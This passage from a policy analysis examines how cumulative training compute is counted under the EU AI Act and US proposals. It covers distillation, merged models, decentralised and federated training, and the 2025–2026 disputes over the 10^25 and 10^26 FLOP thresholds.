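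All these rules become harder to apply when copies of a model learn separately. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. If a developer splits the 10 billion daily tokens over 1,000 such copies, each copy trains on 10 million tokens and adds 6 × 10^18 FLOP a day. Counting each copy's compute separately reflects what that copy has learned, but it lets a developer do any amount of training without crossing the threshold by dividing the work among enough copies. Adding the copies' compute together prevents this, but the total may not correspond to any model that exists. A thousand copies that have each learned one company's filing system are not equivalent to a single very capable model, and the total would grow with the number of customers.

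The Commission's guidelines can support either approach. They treat all later development by the provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, which favours pooling if the provider runs the copies itself. But they also make control over the weights important in deciding who has modified a model. If the copies learn on customers' own machines, each customer may count as a separate modifier and would need more than 1,200 years to reach one-third of the original compute.

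However, a developer could let copies learn from different customers and then average their weights into one model. Erben and colleagues would count the merged model's shared original training once and add each copy's separate training. After a year, each copy in the example would have a total barely above 8 × 10^24 FLOP, but the merged model would start at 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP.

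## Adding up computation across models, sites and owners

When copies of one model are merged, the compute for their shared original training only has to be counted once. The total is harder to calculate when a model depends on others that were trained separately, such as a teacher model that generated its training data or several older models whose weights it contains. Training one model on machines in many places still uses a definite amount of compute, but if the machines have different owners, perhaps none of them has the records to calculate it.

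### Three rules for deciding what counts

Erben and colleagues propose three rules for working out a model's cumulative compute:

- Count any computation that directly updates the final model's weights, and any that creates training inputs which depend on the model's current state.
- Estimate the total from both the hardware and the model, and average the two results.
- Ignore smaller items that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for them.

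Whether the computation used to produce training inputs counts toward a particular model depends on how reusable those inputs are. If a model learns from its own latest answers, the computation that produced them counts toward that model, because the answers would be much less useful to a different one. The computation used to make a standard dataset doesn't count toward any particular model, because the dataset can be used to train any number of them.

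The main text of the study recommends averaging the two estimates with the geometric mean, the square root of their product. Estimates of 0.8 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP give 0.94 × 10^25, just under the European threshold. An annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, which gives 0.93 × 10^25. The choice hardly matters, because one estimate is typically 1.4 times the other, and at that ratio the two means differ by only 1.4%.

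Erben and colleagues chose 20% by rounding up the error that remains after averaging. They argue that thresholds a factor of ten apart need no greater precision. That is true for most models, but a developer could use 9 × 10^24 FLOP on the main training and 2 × 10^24 on smaller items. The smaller items would be only 18% of the total, but leaving them out would put the model below the 10^25 threshold. The European Commission's guidelines have no 20% exemption, although they accept estimates with a 30% margin of error.

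### AlphaGo Zero and Tülu

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, shows how much the rule for counting computation spent on training inputs can matter. During training, the program searched through possible continuations before each move, and the network learned to prefer the moves that the search favoured. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move and the training on that move took about 10^11 FLOP. The search therefore used about 540 times as much computation, and counting only the weight updates would miss 99.8% of the total.

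Under the proposed rules, the search counts because it used the network's current evaluations and produced positions suited to the network's level of play. AlphaGo Zero can only play Go, so the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models would not apply to it. But a language model that learns by reinforcement from its own attempts at a problem raises the same accounting question.

Building Tülu 405B from Llama 3.1 405B added only a tiny amount of computation. The Allen Institute for AI gave the Llama model new post-training, which included direct preference optimisation. For this step, the model being trained and other models answered a set of prompts. Another strong model graded the answers, and software paired better ones with worse ones. Training then made the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely, using a frozen copy of the model as a reference point.

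The prompts, answers and grades could help train other models, so Erben and colleagues leave out the work of producing them. They count the training itself, at six operations per weight per token, and the frozen copy's calculations, at two. For 150 million tokens, that comes to

8 × (405 × 10^9) × (150 × 10^6) ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP

This is about 1/80,000 of the compute behind the original model. It raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

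Erben and colleagues note that such methods can improve particular abilities, including some that matter for systemic risk, much more than the average. A regulator could therefore ask a provider to report this compute even though it is far below 20%. The regulator might learn something useful about the technique, but adding 5 × 10^20 to 3.8 × 10^25 would not change the model's classification under any threshold in force.

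### Distillation and synthetic data

In the earlier distillation example, a company uses Llama 3.1 405B to generate a trillion tokens of private text for training an 8-billion-parameter model. Erben and colleagues would count only the 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP used to train the smaller model, because the text could be used to train any model. The Commission also counts the 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP used to generate the text, which makes the total about 18 times as large.

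The large model could instead read existing text and supply its probability for every possible next token, and the small model could learn from these "soft labels". Reading a trillion tokens takes the large model as many operations as writing them. Erben and colleagues would count this work, which they class as dependent on the model in training. That classification is doubtful by their own test, because a frozen large model's probabilities for a fixed text stay the same however much the small model learns, and the company could save them to train another model. The probabilities would depend on the small model's current state only if the large model were assessing text that the small model had just written.

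Recital 111 in the AI Act's preamble lists "synthetic data generation" among the activities that count towards cumulative compute. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out the generation of any data that other models could reuse, and acknowledge that this conflicts with the recital. They argue mainly that such data can move easily from one training run to another, and that producing it does not directly update the model's weights. They add that synthetic text is similar to human text, and that an auditor would find it hard to tell whether a dataset contains any, let alone which model wrote it.

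The compute behind each training example also depends on how strictly the developer filters. If the company in the example kept one answer in ten, generating enough text to keep a trillion tokens would take 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If it kept one in a hundred, it would take 8.1 × 10^25. The Commission counts the compute used to generate discarded data, so stricter filtering alone would move an 8-billion-parameter model from below the European threshold to well above it. Stricter filtering probably improves the model, but there is no reason to expect a tenfold increase in compute to improve it as much as it would in pre-training.

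Developers often cannot know how much compute was used to generate their synthetic data. UltraFeedback, a public dataset of graded answers, came from 17 models, and the developers of many of them have not disclosed their compute. A company that buys text from a closed model cannot find out which chips produced it or how many active parameters the model has, so it cannot use either method of estimation. Erben and colleagues want companies that generate data and companies that buy it to be treated alike. The Commission's rule formally does this by covering all synthetic data that is not public, but only companies that generate their own data can follow it accurately.

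The Commission's reading is closer to the recital, and it includes work that improves a model. But it leaves out the largest contribution to the small model in the example, the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta used to train the teacher. Erben and colleagues leave that out too, because nobody can reliably work out what share of a teacher's training a student has inherited.

### Merged models and discarded experiments

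Developers often average the weights a model had at several points in one training run, because the average tends to perform better on new data. Each checkpoint continues from the one before, so the total computation is that of the run. Erben and colleagues treat models that branch from a shared base and train on different data as they treat merged copies, counting the base's computation only once.

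Suppose the base took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and each of ten branches added 3 × 10^23. If the developer merges all ten, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. If it merges the best three and abandons the others, the total is 8.9 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues exclude abandoned branches because they think such branches add to general knowledge, much as earlier published research does. The Commission likewise excludes experiments whose only benefit is what the staff learned from them. But choosing the best three of ten branches is much like choosing the best ten of a hundred samples, and the Commission does count rejected samples.

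The table compares the two approaches.

| Computation | Proposed rules | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Answers or games that the model produces for its own training | Count | Count unless the data are public |
| Reusable synthetic data | Does not count | Counts unless public, including discarded data |
| Training a distillation teacher | Does not count | Does not count |
| Training helper models, such as reward models | Counts only if the two models learn from each other | Does not count |
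| Merged models | Shared base once, plus each branch | All training behind the combined weights |
| Mixture built from existing models | Largest model only | All training behind the combined weights |
| Abandoned experiments | Do not count | Do not count if they only taught the staff something |

### Do ten models of 10^25 make one of 10^26?

Erben and colleagues consider a developer that takes ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, and joins them into a mixture of experts. They recommend recording the largest single total, 10^25 FLOP, instead of the sum. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider that builds on existing weights also counts the compute used to produce them, for a total of 10^26 FLOP plus any training after the models are joined.

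The sum is correct as a count of operations, and it matches how analysts count an ordinary mixture of experts, where the total covers the training of every expert on the tokens it received. But experts that train together can divide the work between them. Ten models trained separately each learn grammar, common facts and basic reasoning from the beginning, and much of their computation goes into learning the same things ten times. A developer with 10^26 FLOP for a single run could train a model with roughly three times as many parameters as one of the ten, on roughly three times as much text. By Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, its loss would be about 11% lower.

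How close the mixture comes to that depends on what the ten models learned. If they were trained on similar text, it may be only slightly better than the best of them. If each specialised in a different field, the mixture could cover far more fields than any one model without outperforming the specialist in any of them. Erben and colleagues support their choice by comparing the mixture to an ensemble, a system that sends each request to one of several separate models or picks the best of their answers. Ensembles typically have no abilities that their members lack. The analogy is weaker if the developer keeps training the mixture, because the experts can then adapt to one another.

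The recommendation to record only the largest total when models are placed side by side also fits poorly with the study's other advice. If a developer fuses separately trained text and image models, Erben and colleagues add their totals. If it averages the weights of models trained on different data, they add all the training that the models do not share. Ten models with no common base, each trained with 10^25 operations, would therefore count as 10^26 when averaged but 10^25 when placed side by side. Erben and colleagues accept that recording only the largest total could understate a mixture of one large model and many slightly smaller ones, and say regulators may need to switch to the sum if such mixtures become common.

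Using the sum does limited harm in the EU because a provider can contest the result. California has no such procedure, and its definition refers to "a preceding foundation model" in the singular, so it is unclear how to treat ten such models.

### Training in many places

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two ways to train a model across distant sites. Large companies can link their own data centres, as they have done for several frontier models, or a community can train a model over the internet without central control.

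A company that links its own data centres can easily count the total computation by adding up its records from every site. Power supply is a strong reason to link sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a ten-gigawatt network that could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, which is 500 times the American threshold. A threshold on training compute applies to such a run just as it would at a single site. The revoked US order's separate reporting rule for computing clusters, however, assessed each data centre individually.

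Sites can also belong to different public or private owners. In *Pooling Europe's compute*, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) examine whether distributed training could help Europe, which has too little power at any one site and a small, scattered stock of chips. They name political coordination between member states as an obstacle.

Distance is a problem because the machines have to exchange so much data. In ordinary large-scale training, each group of chips has a copy of the model and works on its own share of the text. After every step, the groups exchange their proposed changes to the weights and apply the average. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that for a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, each exchange over a typical home connection would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

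DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer. Each site, or node, starts with the same weights and trains alone for many steps. It then sends out the change in each weight. In the simplest version, the nodes average these changes and add the result to the starting weights. If a weight starts at 0.50 and three nodes move it to 0.56, 0.52 and 0.48, the average change is 0.02, and all three continue from 0.52. Douillard and colleagues found that nodes could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance, which cuts communication by a factor of 500.

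The 6ND formula still works, because each token takes the same number of operations whichever node processes it. But those operations improve the model less, because its copies drift apart between exchanges. According to Epoch AI, going from one node to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run on 10,000 nodes would need six times as much compute as a centralised one to perform as well. A model trained that way with 10^25 FLOP would perform like an ordinary model trained with about 1.7 × 10^24, so a compute threshold would overestimate its capability.

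### The largest decentralised runs

INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2024, was an early demonstration at a useful scale. It has 10 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens:

6 × (10 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^22 FLOP

The run used less computation than even the Commission's 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models. It ran on up to 14 nodes with 112 H100 chips in total, and the nodes exchanged weight changes every 100 steps.

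*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run about eight times larger. The model has 72 billion parameters and trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the European threshold. At least 70 participants took part, joining and leaving as they liked. Each had to supply at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips, and up to 20 contributed to any one round.

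In each round, the participants trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates in about 70 seconds. INTELLECT-1's exchanges had taken 8.3 minutes, although its model was a seventh of the size. The newer exchanges were faster mainly because participants compressed their updates. Each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 weight changes, rounded to two bits each, and saved the rest to add to later updates. This made each exchange about 146 times smaller.

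Covenant-72B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored higher than Llama 2 70B on MMLU (67.1% against 65.6%) but lower on most of the other basic tests. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is a bit old-fashioned now.

The run also raises the question of whether to count rejected work. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, but the software that checked their quality accepted only 16.9. If the rejected participants each did as much training as the accepted ones, the chips performed about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP in all, 44% more than the 6ND figure. Some rejected participants may have copied other people's updates without doing any training, which would make the total lower. Erben and colleagues' rules exclude rejected work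 because it never changed the final weights. A count based on hardware would include it unless someone subtracted it.

Orion-100B, a later model from the company Macrocosmos, has 100 billion parameters. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls its training the largest decentralised run publicly announced, but it probably used less training compute than Covenant-72B. The article reports that the run used 48 A100 chips, which would need about a year at their full advertised speed to perform Covenant-72B's 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

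Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* explains that in most earlier runs every participant held the whole model, so the participant with the least memory limited its size. Holding Covenant-72B meant renting equipment at about $50 an hour. Orion-100B splits the model between machines, so someone with a single A100 can take part. No participant performs all the operations for even one token, but the participants' operations still add up to 6ND.

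Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. They were about 1,000 times smaller than the largest frontier runs, and would take about five and a half years to catch up if both trends continued. Recent growth looks slower. Between INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026, the computation used in the largest decentralised run rose eightfold in about 15 months, or roughly fivefold a year, though two runs are too few to establish a trend.

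Decentralised training could reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP much sooner than it could reach the frontier, because the threshold stays fixed. If the compute used in decentralised runs grew 20-fold a year from the level of Covenant-72B, it would pass the threshold in about one year. At fivefold growth, it would take just under two. Finding enough chips may be harder than solving the remaining technical problems. At the pace Lidin and colleagues report, 20 participants perform about 8 × 10^16 FLOP per second and would need four years to reach the threshold. Epoch AI calculates that Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, could have supplied about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak. It thinks decentralised projects are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

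### Federated learning

Federated learning uses a similar cycle of local training and averaging, but its purpose is to train on data that participants cannot or do not want to share, such as hospital records or what people type on their phones. A coordinator sends everyone the current model. Each participant trains it on its own data and returns only the changes to the weights. The coordinator averages these changes, usually giving more weight to participants with more data, and sends out the new version for the next round.

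The total compute is 6N multiplied by all the tokens that the participants processed. If five hospitals each train an 8-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, the sum is

6 × (8 × 10^9) × 5 × (20 × 10^9) = 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP

When hospitals train a model together without sharing patient records, the coordinator knows the number of parameters, N, but relies on the hospitals to report the number of tokens. In Covenant-72B, by contrast, the organisers assigned the text to participants, and the software could test whether an update had improved the model's predictions on it. Hospitals cannot allow this check without giving someone access to the records. In some federated systems, encryption also hides the individual updates, so the coordinator sees only their sum. A regulator could still ask each participant for its chip-hours without learning anything about patients.

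### Who reports and who can check

According to the law firm Freshfields, the EU guidelines typically treat the coordinator of a group of organisations that develop a model together as its provider, or otherwise the group itself. A publicly funded European project could usually settle this easily in its founding agreement. For Covenant-72B, the obvious candidate is Covenant AI, the company that ran the project. The model generates text and was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, so it meets the Commission's criterion for a general-purpose model, and someone would have a provider's duties if it were on the EU market. It is less clear who would have those duties if a network trained and released a model with no company or foundation in charge.

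California's definition of a frontier developer depends on the computation that a "person" has used or intends to use. If ten organisations each supplied 2 × 10^25 operations to one training run, the total would exceed 10^26, but a court would have to decide whether the coordinator had "used" the computation the others supplied.

When training passes from one company to another, Erben and colleagues recommend notifying the regulator once it is reasonably certain that the original training and the additions will together exceed the threshold. This timing is sensible, but the second company needs to know how much compute the first one used. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the second company may also have no duty to notify anyone if its own share stays below the one-third limit.

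Outsiders need the right records to check a training-compute total. For a company with several data centres, they can start with the hardware records. Erben and colleagues suggest that the company's notification describe the chips used at each stage of training and, for runs across several locations, possibly the network between them. They also suggest comparing the declared total with energy use, and protecting employees who reveal that figures are false. If several cloud companies host a run, a regulator needs records from all of them, because each can confirm only its own part.

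When dozens of independent owners supply the hardware, the records are scattered. A register of large computing clusters, which Erben and colleagues also suggest, would not list a participant with eight chips. Counting the computation from the model can be easier. Lidin and colleagues published the model's size, its training text and the settings for each round. Anyone can use these to calculate that each accepted update represents about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, then multiply by the number of updates. Few frontier companies publish enough for an outsider to do the same.

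Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to add up and harder to verify. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect had more than 800 nodes generate attempts at problems, while a smaller group of machines used the attempts to update a 32-billion-parameter model. Epoch AI reports that generating the attempts took four times as much compute as the training nodes used. Under Erben and colleagues' rules, this compute counts, as AlphaGo Zero's searches do, because the attempts came from recent versions of the model being trained. The total is therefore five times the amount that would be recorded on the training machines. The nodes that generate attempts run the model much as they would to serve a customer, so their activity is hard to recognise as training.

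Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that governments should still be able to track who is training frontier models, but warns that a shift to reinforcement learning could make this harder. Epoch AI says that if enforcement depends on finding large data centres, the scale of decentralised training limits which models regulation can reach. So far, the largest decentralised runs have used far less compute than the thresholds for systemic-risk and frontier models.

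## Whether the threshold should rise, fall or follow the frontier

The legal thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations both date from 2023. Since then, developers have found more efficient methods, which is a reason to lower the threshold, and the largest training runs have grown, which is a reason to raise it. People who agree on both facts can still disagree about which way the threshold should move, because they want it to serve different purposes.

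### A fixed danger or the current leaders

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears at 10^25 FLOP and lawmakers want to cover every model that has it. If the compute required halves every nine months, they have to lower the threshold to 1.6 × 10^24 within two years. Other lawmakers may want to examine the newest leading models, because nobody knows yet what those can do. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, they have to raise the threshold to 1.6 × 10^26 over the same two years, which is about 100 times the lowered threshold.

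A threshold that stays at 10^25 FLOP becomes worse over time at identifying both dangerous models and frontier models. It misses models trained with less compute that are now as dangerous as those it was originally meant to cover, and it covers more and more models that are well behind the frontier.

Lowering the threshold correctly is hard. Published estimates of efficiency gains range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, so after two years a regulator would not know whether to divide the threshold by 2.5 or by 3,600. A lower threshold would also cover smaller companies. At the chip price and speed used earlier, a run of 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP costs about $2 million. Erben and colleagues therefore advise the EU to stop trying to track a fixed level of capability and to use compute only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

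Staffing supports the same conclusion. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when the Commission's enforcement powers were about to begin (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is two to four people per model if the threshold covers 10 to 20 models, but only about one for every three models if it covers a hundred.

A threshold that follows the frontier stops covering older dangers. A model that could help with a biological weapon in 2026 can still do so in 2029, when many cheaper models may match it, so other rules would have to cover the models below the threshold.

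### How many models each threshold would cover

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They began with the total compute used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of 6.3-fold, estimated from training runs between 2017 and 2023, and 3.4-fold, estimated from chip supply and spending. They gave the lower estimate three times the weight of the higher one, a choice they call subjective. They assumed that 40% of the compute would go to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that, with the rest going to experiments, serving users and other work.

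Kumar and Manning next divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In past data, a few large models used nearly all of the compute. Models released in 2023 used about 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP in total, of which Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest, used 5 × 10^25. Gemini Ultra and the other models within a factor of ten of it accounted for 90% of the total. Kumar and Manning assumed that this pattern would continue. Their simulation draws models at random in each size range until the models drawn have used up that range's share of the compute.

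The table compares their forecasts with the range from Erben and colleagues and an actual count by Epoch AI. The intervals for 2028 are 90% ranges.

| Source | Date | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's count, cited by Kumar and Manning | April 2025 | about 30 | 2 |
| Erben and colleagues' forecasts | August 2025 to August 2026 | 25 to 2,007 | not compared here |
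| Kumar and Manning's forecast | end of 2028 | 103 to 306, median 165 | 45 to 148, median 81 |

The top of Erben and colleagues' range is more than six times the top of Kumar and Manning's, even though it is for a date more than two years earlier. Erben and colleagues' range is too wide for a regulator to plan its staffing around. Kumar and Manning's is narrower, but it depends on a database of notable models, such as those that are widely cited, costly or heavily used. They say this makes their medians closer to lower bounds, especially for models well behind the frontier. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months, which fits the lower forecasts better than the top of Erben and colleagues' range.

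For other reasons, the forecasts may be too high, particularly for 10^26. The EU would not regulate a model available only in China, and its rules for general-purpose models may not cover some image and video generators. The assumption that 40% of compute goes to training released models may also be too high, since media reports indicate that OpenAI spent most of its 2024 compute on experiments. If companies keep making leading models with fairly small final training runs, the number of models above 10^26 will grow more slowly than the trend from 2017 to 2023 implies.

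Even so, raising a fixed threshold only delays the growth in the number of models it covers. In the median forecast, a threshold of 10^26 will cover 81 models at the end of 2028, almost three times as many as the 10^25 threshold covered in April 2025.

### A threshold that moves with the largest run

Kumar and Manning also considered a relative threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Their median forecasts are 14 to 16 new qualifying models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. These medians are close to the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues want regulators to examine.

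The count stays level because growth cancels out. Suppose the largest run takes 15% of a year's training compute, the models within a factor of ten of it take 90% in total, and the average one is 40% as large as the largest. The number of such models is

0.90 / (0.15 × 0.40) = 15

whether the year's total is 10^26 or 10^28 FLOP. The count changes if spending becomes more or less concentrated. If the largest run took only 5% of the total, 45 models would qualify.

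These are new models each year, so the regulator must also decide what happens to old ones. If models stay covered once they qualify, the list reaches about 60 after four years. If a model drops off when the threshold rises above its training compute, its provider can stop testing it even though people still use it and it is as capable as before.

A rising threshold also quickly stops covering models at any fixed level of capability. The table assumes that the largest training run now uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that this figure grows fourfold a year, while the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every nine months.

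| Years from now | Largest run (FLOP) | Relative threshold | Compute needed to match today's best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 4.8 × 10^27 | 4.8 × 10^26 | 4.7 × 10^25 |

After one year, a developer could match today's best model without crossing the threshold. If the threshold had stayed at 3 × 10^25, that would have taken about two and a half years.

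Another weakness of the rule is that somebody has to know the size of the largest run. David Sacks puts the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, which would set the threshold at 10^26. If the largest run were really 3 × 10^26, the threshold would be 3 × 10^25, and a model trained with 5 × 10^25 would be above it instead of below. A leader that conceals its largest run therefore keeps the threshold too low and puts extra duties on smaller rivals. By overstating a total or training one enormous model, it could instead raise the threshold and exempt its own smaller models from those duties.

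Regulators could collect developers' training-compute totals in confidence. But developers need to know the threshold before they start training, and if it is set at a tenth of the leader's total, anyone who knows it can work out that total. Publishing a rounded threshold would hide the exact total while still giving developers some warning.

The number of covered models also stays level only if the leading developers keep enlarging their training runs. If they stop at 3 × 10^26 FLOP while everyone else's runs keep growing, more models will come within a factor of ten of the record each year, and the regulator's list will grow just as it does under a fixed threshold. The best new model might also need less than a tenth of the record compute, and the rule would then miss it. GPT-5 was already a step in that direction, because it was trained with less compute than the record.

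### Raising the number or letting providers rebut it

Erben and colleagues propose a simpler change, in which the Commission would raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it twice a year. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, it would double between reviews, so the threshold could not fall far behind. It would grow fourfold between yearly reviews like California's, and sixteenfold between reviews held every two years.

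In April 2025, about 30 models were above 10^25 FLOP and only 2 were above 10^26, so neither threshold matched the target of 10 to 20 models. The case for 10^26 depended on more leading models soon passing it. Fewer have done so than the trend suggested, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less compute than that. If the European threshold had been 10^26, the Commission would have had to find and designate those models one at a time.

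Regulators could also keep a low threshold and make it easier for providers of harmless models to escape it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in July 2025, experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported both an updated threshold and a rebuttal mechanism. The AI Act already allows a form of rebuttal, so the practical questions are how easy it should be for a provider to win one and how quickly the Commission must decide.

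A low threshold with rebuttal puts most of the work on companies, which have to supply the evidence, while a high threshold with designation puts it on the regulator, which has to find dangerous models below the threshold before it can designate them. The low threshold therefore suits an office with 36 evaluators better, provided that rebuttals are routine enough to handle in bulk. It would lose that advantage if a hundred providers each submitted a long technical argument.

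### The European dispute

France and Germany wanted the Commission to raise the threshold in 2025, to ease the burden on their own companies. Erben and colleagues support the same change for a different reason. A higher threshold would exempt a European company whose models are well behind the leaders, but also an American or Chinese company that reached the frontier with an efficient method.

The Commission planned to brief member states on an update at the European AI Board meeting on 18 September 2025. Bertuzzi reported that the Commission preferred to keep the matter separate from the wider effort to simplify EU digital rules, which later produced the Digital Omnibus. The Omnibus could therefore pass without settling the question.

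The internal Commission note of February 2026 that made the review a priority also listed the criteria for systemic risk among the "de-prioritised" items, according to LexisNexis, though it was unclear whether that ruled out work on them for the year. Those criteria guide the Commission when it designates a model below the threshold, so if it raises the threshold before updating them, it will rely more heavily on the old criteria.

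By April the Commission had not committed to a change, despite requests from governments and experts, and the threshold was still 10^25 when enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Bertuzzi described the issue as an early test of how well the Act can adapt to the market while staying predictable for companies. Predictability is a reason to delay, because developers plan large runs months ahead and want to know which duties will apply when the runs finish. It is also a reason to announce a review schedule, so that developers can anticipate changes.

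### The draft federal bill

In the United States, by contrast, Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower threshold in June 2026. *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* proposes federal duties for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. The duties would apply only to developers that also earn over $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The framework recommends that a government agency review these criteria at least once a year.

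Anthropic then turned the proposal into a draft bill and circulated it in Congress. *Politico* published a leaked copy on 16 October. The draft would let the government seek to block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).

Sacks objected the next day in a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", which appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes reports that on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation, Sacks again brought up the burden on smaller developers.

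Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the draft's critics in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He called the draft "a translation of" the June framework's ideas "into legislative language" and said that Anthropic had shared it with a few congressional offices that wanted to see what a bill might look like. He defended its definition of catastrophic harm as coming directly from California law, but added that it was probably time to re-evaluate such thresholds, referring to the amount of harm rather than the amount of compute.

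In its framework, Anthropic bases its criteria, including the 10^25 FLOP threshold, on the current understanding of what it takes to train "potentially dangerous models". It adds that the compute needed may fall over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. Sacks judges the threshold by whether it still marks the frontier, and by his own figure for the leading models it clearly does not. But Anthropic is concerned with whether a model trained with that much compute could be dangerous, and efficiency gains make that more likely every year, wherever the frontier is.

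Sacks is right that a fixed number covers more models over time, as Kumar and Manning's forecast shows. His conclusion about Silicon Valley is much weaker, because under the framework's criteria a start-up that crosses the compute threshold has no duties unless it also meets one of the financial tests. Those tests mostly determine which companies have duties. At the price used earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $12.5 million, little more than 1% of a $1 billion research budget. Almost any company that spends that much on AI research could cross the compute threshold if it trained its own large models. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, a run that reached it would take an eighth of the budget, and a company could more plausibly stay below the threshold while building very capable models.

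Supporters of stronger regulation had other complaints. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the draft would override the three states' frontier-AI laws. The draft would cover more models than the state laws, but Hashim considers its rules too weak. Evaluators could certify their own qualifications, and the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court before it could stop a model.

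He also calls the draft "remarkably rigid", because Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe. With state laws overridden, only Congress could strengthen the rules. This rigidity fits badly with the framework's advice to review the criteria every year and its warning that dangerous models may need less compute in future. Cimino promised to revise the language on state laws, but Mowshowitz thought such changes could not fix the draft's deeper problems.

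Neither side had won by early December 2026. Sacks did not propose a threshold in these statements, but a tenth of his estimate for the leading models would be 10^26, the threshold the three states already use.
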